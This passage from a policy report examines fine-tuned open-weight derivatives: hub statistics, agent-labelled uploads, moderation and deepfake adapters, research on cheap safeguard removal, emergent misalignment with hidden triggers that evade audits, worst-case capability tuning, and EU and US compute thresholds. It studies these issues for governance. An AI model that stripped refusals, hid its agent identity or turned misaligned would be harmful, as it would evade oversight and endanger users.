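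Old models dominate the download rankings for similar reasons. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026, as The AI Wire notes, and only one of them is also among the 25 most liked. Developers build a model into their software and leave it there. A list of the most downloaded models therefore shows what old software depends on, and a harmful fine-tune published last week would not appear on it. This makes download figures a limited guide to which models to audit.

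### What the public counts leave out and what they inflate

A hub's public figures omit private repositories, models that never leave a fine-tuning service (such as customers' versions of closed models), and adapters that people train at home and save to a disk. Hugging Face lets any user keep a model private, and a company that has fine-tuned a model on its customers' letters will normally do so. The figures also omit models on other hubs, such as ModelScope and Civitai, a popular site for image generators. Nobody knows how many models are unpublished. They could outnumber the published ones several times over, since most businesses have no reason to publish a model that gives them an advantage.

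Other practices also push the counts up. Every GGUF conversion is a new repository containing the same model, often at several precisions. The number of repositories that declare GGUF support grew by 464% in seven months, while the number for Transformers, the standard library for running and training models, grew by 16%. A person experimenting with settings may upload each attempt. Some projects upload thousands of models. Gensyn, which lets volunteers' computers train models together, has 3,183 declared derivatives, nearly all fine-tunes, from only five base models.

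The count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives is best read as a measure of public activity, which is growing, since the declared total on Hugging Face rose in every report of 2026. It is not a count of the different behaviours that someone would have to check, and people may have modified more Qwen models than it includes.

### Who uploads

Most of this work comes from people outside the large companies. Of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, Alibaba's Qwen team published 54. Research cited in Hugging Face's spring report found that independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Hugging Face describes these developers as individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's models, and says they steer much of what ordinary users can run.

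Companies also make derivatives, some of them very large. Chinese developers released the largest open model in almost every month of 2026, and most American releases above 100 billion parameters were built on Chinese models. An American regulator with questions for the upstream developer would often have to contact a company in Beijing or Hangzhou.

There is less evidence about AI agents as uploaders. In April 2026 Hugging Face began adding a label to requests made through its Python library, so that a request from Anthropic's coding agent carries the tag "agent/claude-code". Hugging Face has recorded tens of millions of labelled requests and publishes each agent's share by month and by day.

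Claude Code's share of labelled requests was 67.8% in April, 6.4% in May and 23.9% in June, and The AI Wire reports 44.4% for July. Hugging Face warns against using the April figures because different agents added the label at different times. In May, the share from agents with no registered name rose from 4.5% to 59.8%, so a change in labelling may explain some of Claude Code's apparent drop.

These data cannot show how many models agents have made. Hugging Face publishes only percentages, not totals, and an agent's share combines everything it does on the hub, from searching for a dataset to uploading a finished model. The label is useful for statistics, but it is voluntary. The library looks for settings that reveal which agent is running, and anyone who wants to hide an agent can remove those settings or contact the hub without the library.

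According to 凤凰网, the autumn report found that about one in seven new repositories in September 2026 came from a client with an agent label. Repositories here include datasets and Spaces (small web applications that run on the hub) as well as models. The hub gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of the year, or 200,000 a month. If September was typical, labelled agents created some 28,000 repositories that month. About 6,500 of those were Spaces, which leaves at most 22,000 models and datasets together. Some of the models would be conversions or plain copies, which involve no training.

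The true number could also be higher. In the thirty-cent job that Hugging Face demonstrated in 2025, the agent submits the job from the user's computer, but Hugging Face's own machine uploads the finished model to the hub. The settings that identify the agent stay on the user's computer unless the agent passes them along. Without them, the upload probably looks like any other, and the count would miss the kind of model most relevant to this report.

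### What hubs prohibit, gate and remove

A hub is one of the few places where a single company can act on a published model. Hugging Face's content policy bans, among other things, harassment, malware, spam, deliberately deceptive content and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Users can report a repository, and staff can ask its owner for changes, restrict access or disable it.

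In June 2022, Hugging Face restricted access to a model called GPT-4chan and then disabled downloads. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on several years of posts from 4chan's most notorious political forum. He then let the model post there, and it wrote fluent racist abuse. Copies made before Hugging Face disabled downloads remained available elsewhere. The case was unusually easy to notice because Kilcher had announced the model in a video.

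Gating is a milder measure, usually imposed by the repository's owner. Before downloading the files, users must log in, share their username and email address, and sometimes answer questions. The owner can approve requests by hand or automatically. Meta has long gated its Llama models this way. But the gate covers only one repository. A user who gets access can fine-tune the model, upload the result to a new repository and choose whether to gate it, and community accounts have published ungated copies of Llama for years. The details users give are also weak evidence of identity, since a free email address is enough.

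Hugging Face also checks files automatically, but for hidden code. Some model file formats can carry code that runs on the computer of whoever opens the file. By April 2025 Protect AI, a security company that scans the hub for such code, had examined 4.47 million model versions and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. A fine-tuned model that writes excellent phishing emails would pass these scans, because its file contains only numbers and somebody has to run the model to find out what it does.

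Hugging Face's published totals don't show how often it removes models for what they do. The rise from 2.43 to 2.96 million is a net figure, so it would be about the same whether staff had deleted a thousand models in that time or none.

Deleting a base model has little effect on its derivatives. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its repositories from Hugging Face, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, then one of the most widely used image generators. More than 3,300 derivatives still name a Runway model as their base. They kept working because other users had already uploaded copies of the original.

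These rules are set by a private company, Hugging Face, which may soon have a new owner. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises that the hub will remain open to models from every developer, but makes no promise about content rules.

### Deepfake adapters on Civitai and Hugging Face

The best evidence on how removal works in practice concerns image generators. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched the public descriptions of models on Civitai and Hugging Face for versions made to depict a particular real person. They found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96%, and many descriptions indicated that the models were meant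 for making sexual images. The people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Most of the makers used adapters. According to the Oxford researchers, making one takes about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which many gamers own. The models averaged about 430 downloads each, more than most models on Hugging Face get. Models of a few very popular celebrities could have raised that average, but clearly not all of the models were abandoned experiments.

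Both hubs already had rules against sexual images of real people made without their consent. Civitai still allowed models of real people as long as nobody used them for such images on the site, but that rule was nearly useless because anyone could download the adapter and make the images at home. The existing rules and the researchers' count had not led to a general ban, but in May 2025 the prospect of losing card payments led Civitai to ban all models and images of real people. It said the payment companies it was negotiating with required the change, and it also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act in the United States.

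The ban removed thousands of models from Civitai, the site where most people looked for them, but copies remained available elsewhere. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had saved models from Civitai and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Adapters are small enough that one volunteer with an ordinary internet connection can move hundreds in an evening. When one hub tightens its rules and users move the models to another, the second hub has to find the same files again among millions of others.

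The deepfake models were comparatively easy to find because their uploaders wanted other users to find them and wrote down whom each one depicted. The Oxford researchers could therefore count them without running any. Someone who fine-tunes a text model to write scam messages can call it a customer-service assistant, and its page will look like tens of thousands of others.

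## What a small training run can change in a model's behaviour

Detecting a scam model labelled as a customer-service model is worthwhile only if cheap fine-tuning can make a model meaningfully more dangerous. A small run might weaken the refusals that the upstream developer trained into the model, cause side effects, or add a new skill. The evidence is good for weakened refusals, uneven for side effects and fairly limited for new skills.

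### Weakened safeguards

People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites researchers who compromised a closed model's safeguards for under $0.20 through its developer's fine-tuning service.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even harmless training data could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests (cited in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Later work found the same with adapters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists this effect among the accident risks of open models and notes that commonly used datasets can cause it. The average effect may be modest. Rim and colleagues found in 2025 that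 harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models of the standard design (cited in Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026).

More fine-tuning can overwrite a model's refusals, probably because developers teach refusal late, mostly through fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model keeps. A dental practice that trains a model on patient emails could end up with one that answers questions its developer had taught it to decline. The practice would probably never find out, because its patients don't ask such questions.

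### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence to people who wanted money fast and argued for wiping out humanity. A copy trained on secure code did not, so fine-tuning alone could not explain the change. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues define it as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, that appears outside the subject of the training data and does not come from a general loss of ability. Under this definition, a model trained on bad medical advice does not show emergent misalignment just by giving more bad medical advice.

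The original study's best-known rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Other researchers then produced the effect with other data, including wrong medical advice. In the table below, the Llama figure comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) and the rest from earlier work that Schreiber and Goldstein cite. The studies used different questions, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

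| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on selected questions, 6% on those fixed in advance |
| Qwen3-32B | Insecure code | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Wrong medical advice | about 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong medical advice | 0–9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial data | 40.7%, up from 0% |

Some datasets that cause the effect look harmless when each item is read on its own. Examples include lists of aesthetic preferences and sets of facts that together suggest a certain kind of person. Someone screening a customer's data would need some expertise to spot the insecure code, and might find nothing wrong with the preferences.

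In a large replication, Schreiber and Goldstein took 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters and trained one adapter for each on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. They did this twice, with different random starting points, then had the models complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

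Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs. Three did so in one run and seven in neither. The two were also the only open chat models in the group with more than 200 billion parameters. This is fairly reassuring about the jobs that agents run for a few dollars, which use much smaller models. However, the medical results suggest that other data can affect a model with 8 billion parameters.

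The length of training also mattered. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task after eight of the 40 training steps, or about a thousand examples, and was not yet measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs that led to misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. However, avoiding it requires someone to test for it during training. The agents that Rank and colleagues tested were working towards a benchmark score, which would not show that a model was becoming misaligned.

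Researchers still disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. Some think the model already has something like a villainous character from its pretraining, and that narrow bad data strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes this view. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly, which fits the idea but doesn't prove it. Others attribute emergent misalignment to the intent implied by the data, or to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation rests on a different mix of models, data and settings, so nobody can yet test them against each other.

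They built their own benchmark to try to fix this. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with the same settings and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had become worse, so an auditor who saw only the overall score might miss a model that had become deceptive but not abusive. But they trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs often gave different results.

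Small details of the data can also change the results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but once the researchers evened out the length of the responses, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

Several remedies also leave some of the problem in place. One method that changes the training data cut the rate in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but suitable prompts could restore much of the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of three remedies used in production. They reduced misalignment but made some of it appear only in response to particular triggers, including entirely harmless prompts. An auditor who tests finished models with a standard list of questions could therefore pass such a model.

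### Worst-case tests of added skill

Developers of open models can estimate what fine-tuning might add by doing it themselves before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing the open-weight model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who lacks the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers first made a version that refused almost nothing. Then they used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools to make it as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

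The tuned model's biology scores rose considerably, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had practised with a web browser. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored below it on the other three. Human experts were still better at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

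The model's hacking ability hardly improved after the researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither the tuned model nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches. These problems had little to do with security, and training on the puzzles did not correct them.

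OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the tuned versions did not reach the company's "High" level of risk, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the method but not the decision to release. Wallace and colleagues concede that their datasets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out.

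Tse and colleagues' 2026 framework requires a worst-case test of this kind before release, but there is no agreed way to do one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. Governments have also tested open models as released. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, had Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

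### How far the base model sets the limit

OpenAI's results support the view that most small derivatives add little danger. A derivative gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from its base model. If OpenAI barely improved its own model's hacking with a million-dollar effort, a thirty-cent training run is unlikely to do better. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. On this view, a regulator should focus on a few powerful base models and leave the 170,000 Qwen derivatives alone.

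The argument holds for small runs but not for fine-tuning in general. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model, released in October 2026, as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of tasks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A version of K3.1 Pro with no special precautions solved 90.5%. This is a big gain from the same base, but it took a large developer and a training run far beyond what an ordinary customer could buy.

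Much harm also requires only skills that the base model already has. Current models can already write a persuasive email, so a fraudster mainly needs one that will write it in a bank's style without refusing. The deepfake adapters on Civitai added only a person's likeness to image generators that could already draw people. Agents have also tuned small models to outperform the developers' own versions on narrow tasks such as function calling.

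The limit also rises with every new base model. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, which is now well behind the leading models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. A fine-tuned model that adds almost nothing to a dangerous base is still dangerous, and it is easier to misuse if its maker has removed the base's refusals.

### Filtering the training data

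If abilities come mostly from the base model, a developer might make all of its derivatives safer by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter first checked documents against a list of terms linked to biological threats. One version discarded every document with two or more of these terms, which removed about 8% of the pretraining text. In another, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents during the last stage of training and kept some of the harmless ones. This filtering took less than 1% of the total training compute.

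The models pretrained on filtered data did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on other subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models remained resistant after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. By contrast, several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo the protections that developers add after pretraining.

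This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data. Training a model of this size on that much text takes about seven hours on one H100 and costs around $20 at the rental prices assumed earlier. The experiment therefore doesn't show that filtering would stop an attacker with more text and a larger budget. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. Much of the testing used multiple-choice questions, and the models were far weaker than the best open models.

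Filtering has worked less well elsewhere. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that in models trained on DNA and protein sequences, harmful knowledge can survive filtering in the inner layers, where researchers could recover it.

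Moonshot applied the idea to hacking. When it announced K3.1 Pro, the company said that it aimed not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model's hacking had improved steadily during training, and traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. In the test, the model received a program's source code, the program itself and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

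| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Moonshot started from a model that had already finished pretraining, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. The subject being filtered may matter even more than the timing. A developer can leave out facts about pathogens without much effect on a model's other work, but finding and exploiting a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as fixing one. Someone who fine-tuned the released model on security tasks might also recover some of the difference between its 81% score and the 90.5% without filtering.

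### Measuring how much a model has changed

Under European law, a modified model may count as a new model with separate legal duties, which gives regulators a practical reason to measure changes in behaviour. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published a study by Pacchiardi and colleagues on how to decide from a model's behaviour whether it counts as new. They propose either testing the original and modified models directly or estimating the change from facts about the modification.

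One direct test compares capability profiles. Evaluators score the original and the modified model on four broad cognitive abilities and add up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

If the original model scores 3, 4, 2 and 3 on four abilities and the modified model scores 3, 4, 4 and 2, the distance is 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference, which would be 2 here, because the sum includes every ability and grows with successive modifications in the same direction.

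The other direct test compares individual answers. Two models can have the same overall score and still get different questions right, so this test measures how often they agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80% of two-choice questions correctly. If they were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. If they actually agree on 84%, κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Identical models that are certain of their answers score 1, and unrelated models score 0. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every answer. This test can detect narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions.

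Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for general-purpose models because these profiles capture broad changes. This choice is awkward for safety because a model that has stopped refusing requests or become deceptive may have the same abilities as before, so the distance between its profile and the original's would be close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave profiling tendencies to future work.

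Testing every derivative would be slow, so the study also considers proxies: the cost of the modification, the compute, the amount and variety of data, and the number of parameters changed. The Commission's guidelines use compute, with a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that regulators would first need experiments to test whether a proxy predicts anything. For quantization, for instance, researchers could store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter and measure how much each model's profile changes.

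They set no threshold for any of these measures. They argue that choosing one is a legal and political decision, and they had no data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to predict, before anyone has seen the data, how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model.

Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment suggests why such a prediction is hard. For each model, they trained one adapter on secure code and another on insecure code, using the same settings and number of examples. Compute, cost and the number of trained parameters were therefore practically identical, so a regulator with only those figures could not have told which copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 had become misaligned.

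## How compute thresholds treat fine-tuned models

Existing laws use training compute to determine when someone who modifies a model takes on legal duties for it. The European Union has a rule specifically for modified models, and the fine-tuning jobs that coding agents run for a few dollars fall far below its compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois mention fine-tuning only in their definitions of the very large models they regulate, and commentators disagree about what that wording means for someone who fine-tunes another company's model. Whether the same jobs fall below those states' thresholds may depend on whether the base model's compute counts too.

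### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and places more duties on its provider.

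The Act mentions that people may fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when this makes them the new model's provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 fill the gap. A "downstream modifier" becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is compute:

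compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of legal text takes ten times as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text. With a fixed number, the person tuning the larger model would become a provider after training on much less data.

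Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the base model. Alibaba has not disclosed this figure for Qwen, according to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*. If the modifier can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the general threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. These limits are usually stricter than the main rule because most base models used more compute than the threshold for their category. If a base model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a modifier who knows this can use almost 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP before becoming a provider, five times as much as one who can't find or estimate the figure. For many open models, though, the developer publishes the numbers of parameters and training tokens, from which anyone can estimate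 the training compute.

A modifier who exceeds the compute threshold must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties cover only the modification. Modifiers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Modifiers who release the model free of charge under an open-source licence only have to adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary.

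The duties are much heavier when the base model has systemic risk, because the modified model then counts as having it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

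The one-third rule does not apply to a company's changes to its own models. The guidelines treat anything the original provider does after pretraining as part of the same model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would presumably count as a continuation of K3, however much compute the extra training took. The provider's duties would still cover it, because they last for the model's whole life. It is less clear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's own service. The guidelines leave this to individual cases but suggest that control over the weights may be decisive, and here the developer has that control.

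### How many small jobs add up to one third

The Commission's sample model with 600 million parameters took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a third of which is about 4.3 × 10²² FLOP. The model in Hugging Face's thirty-cent job is the same size.

For the fine-tuning job, the guidelines offer a formula based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the chip's top speed and U the share of that speed it achieves. An Nvidia T4 performs at most 65 trillion operations a second, so twenty minutes at full speed gives 1 × 1,200 × (65 × 10¹²) × 1 = 7.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Reaching the one-third threshold would take about 550,000 such jobs. Running them on one T4 would take 21 years and cost about $138,000 at $0.75 an hour. No chip runs at full speed throughout, so the real number of jobs would be higher, perhaps double.

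The agents in *PostTrainBench* had ten hours on an H100, which performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. That is at most 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per job, or 450 times as much as the T4 job. The number of jobs needed depends on how long the developer trained the base model:

| Base model | Original training compute | One third | Ten-hour H100 jobs needed | Chip rental at $2.50–3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
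| 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²² | about 700 | $18,000–21,000 |
| 4 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²³ | about 8,100 | $200,000–240,000 |

The 3.8-billion-parameter model is another of the Commission's examples. Its training compute falls just short of 10²³ FLOP, so the Commission would not normally treat it as general-purpose. The other row is based on the assumption that a developer trained a model of about that size on as much text as the 600-million-parameter one. A start-up with a research budget could cross either threshold, but an afternoon of fine-tuning would not cross one by accident.

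The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says a modifier becomes a provider only in "exceptional circumstances" and presents the high threshold as a way to support innovation.

However, the compute figure is only an indicator, and the underlying test is whether the modification causes a significant change. Suppose someone spends a few dollars stripping the refusals from a model with systemic risk. The model's abilities stay the same, but its systemic risk may well rise significantly, so that person could be a provider under the wording of the test. The guidelines are not binding, allow for individual assessment, and leave the final interpretation of the Act to the EU's Court of Justice. But the FAQ and The Stack's news article on the guidelines, *Not sure if you've developed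 a general purpose AI model or not*, both present the one-third figure as decisive. The guidelines explicitly allow exceptions in both directions for the 10²³ threshold, but include no similar statement about modifications. A small modifier can therefore reasonably expect the Commission to leave them alone, although the text doesn't guarantee it.

### What the European count includes

For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, they use a broader cumulative total, which includes most compute that made the model more capable.

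The difference matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters writes 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training a 600-million-parameter student on those answers takes 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a five-hundredth as much. The cumulative total includes the compute for writing the answers only if they are not publicly accessible, and it never includes the compute for training the teacher. A person who trains a student on a public dataset written by a leading model therefore benefits from that model's training run without counting any of its compute.

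The guidelines treat merges more strictly. When someone combines existing models' weights into a new model, the cumulative total includes the compute used to train those models. But the guidelines don't explain how to count a base that two merged models share, as they do in nearly all useful merges. For example, someone might use a home computer to average the weights of two lightly fine-tuned versions of a base that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The merged model stays below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk if the base counts once, but counting it twice brings the total to 1.6 × 10²⁵, and the law then presumes the model to be among the most capable. Counting the base once makes much more sense, since the second copy adds no further training.

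### From SB 1047 to the laws of 2026

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on advanced AI, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi, explains that a fine-tune below that level remained a derivative of the original model.

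For a base model trained with 10²⁶ operations, this threshold was close to the European fraction. But because the threshold was a fixed number of operations, it would have been only 3% of the original compute for a base model trained with ten times as much.

Supporters and critics of SB 1047 argued over whether the original developer should answer for derivatives. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi rejected the idea that a developer's responsibility should end as soon as anyone fine-tunes its model. He thought this would be much like having no rules for open models, since a developer could add safety measures that are trivial to undo. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53, which California passed the following year, as a pared-down successor.

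SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model that was trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use," enough computing power on it to meet that threshold.

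If a company uses 10²⁰ operations to fine-tune an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10²⁶, the fine-tuned version appears to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. It is less clear whether the company is a frontier developer.

Curl thinks the law seems to count the base model's compute. Airbnb uses Qwen extensively, and if it fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the law was still a bill, concludes the opposite. It argues that a person must have used the 10²⁶ operations themselves, so a company that customises another developer's model has no obligations. A reader objected in the comments that the count expressly includes the original training run.

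The newsletter's argument is stronger. If the base model's compute counted as the fine-tuner's own, anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model would qualify automatically, and the phrase "the person has used" would have no effect. The legislature also said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But the cross-reference to a cumulative count gives the broader reading some support, and a large company's lawyers could not safely ignore that reading.

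New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words. It originally also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but legislators removed that provision and a $100 million cost threshold, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That supports the narrower reading, although building an application on a model is not quite the same as fine-tuning it.

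Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition. The Act omits California's phrase about the computing power the person has used, which makes it easier to include a company that fine-tunes another developer's model. In CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, a commentator named Kudon expects smaller companies that work from open models of this size to "typically fall into that definition". The drafters may have only wanted a shorter sentence, but companies that fine-tune very large models have more reason to worry in Illinois than in California.

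### What a covered fine-tuner would have to do

For most people the dispute has no practical effect yet. Training Qwen3-0.6B took less than one seven-hundredth of 10²⁶ operations, so its derivatives are outside all three laws on either reading. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above the threshold, open or closed. It cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If some of those have open weights, many more people will be fine-tuning models above the threshold.

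Even on the broad reading, a small company's duties would be light. Before releasing a substantially modified frontier model, it would have to publish a short report with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A good model page on Hugging Face already has most of this. The company would also be barred from misleading the public about catastrophic risks and would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

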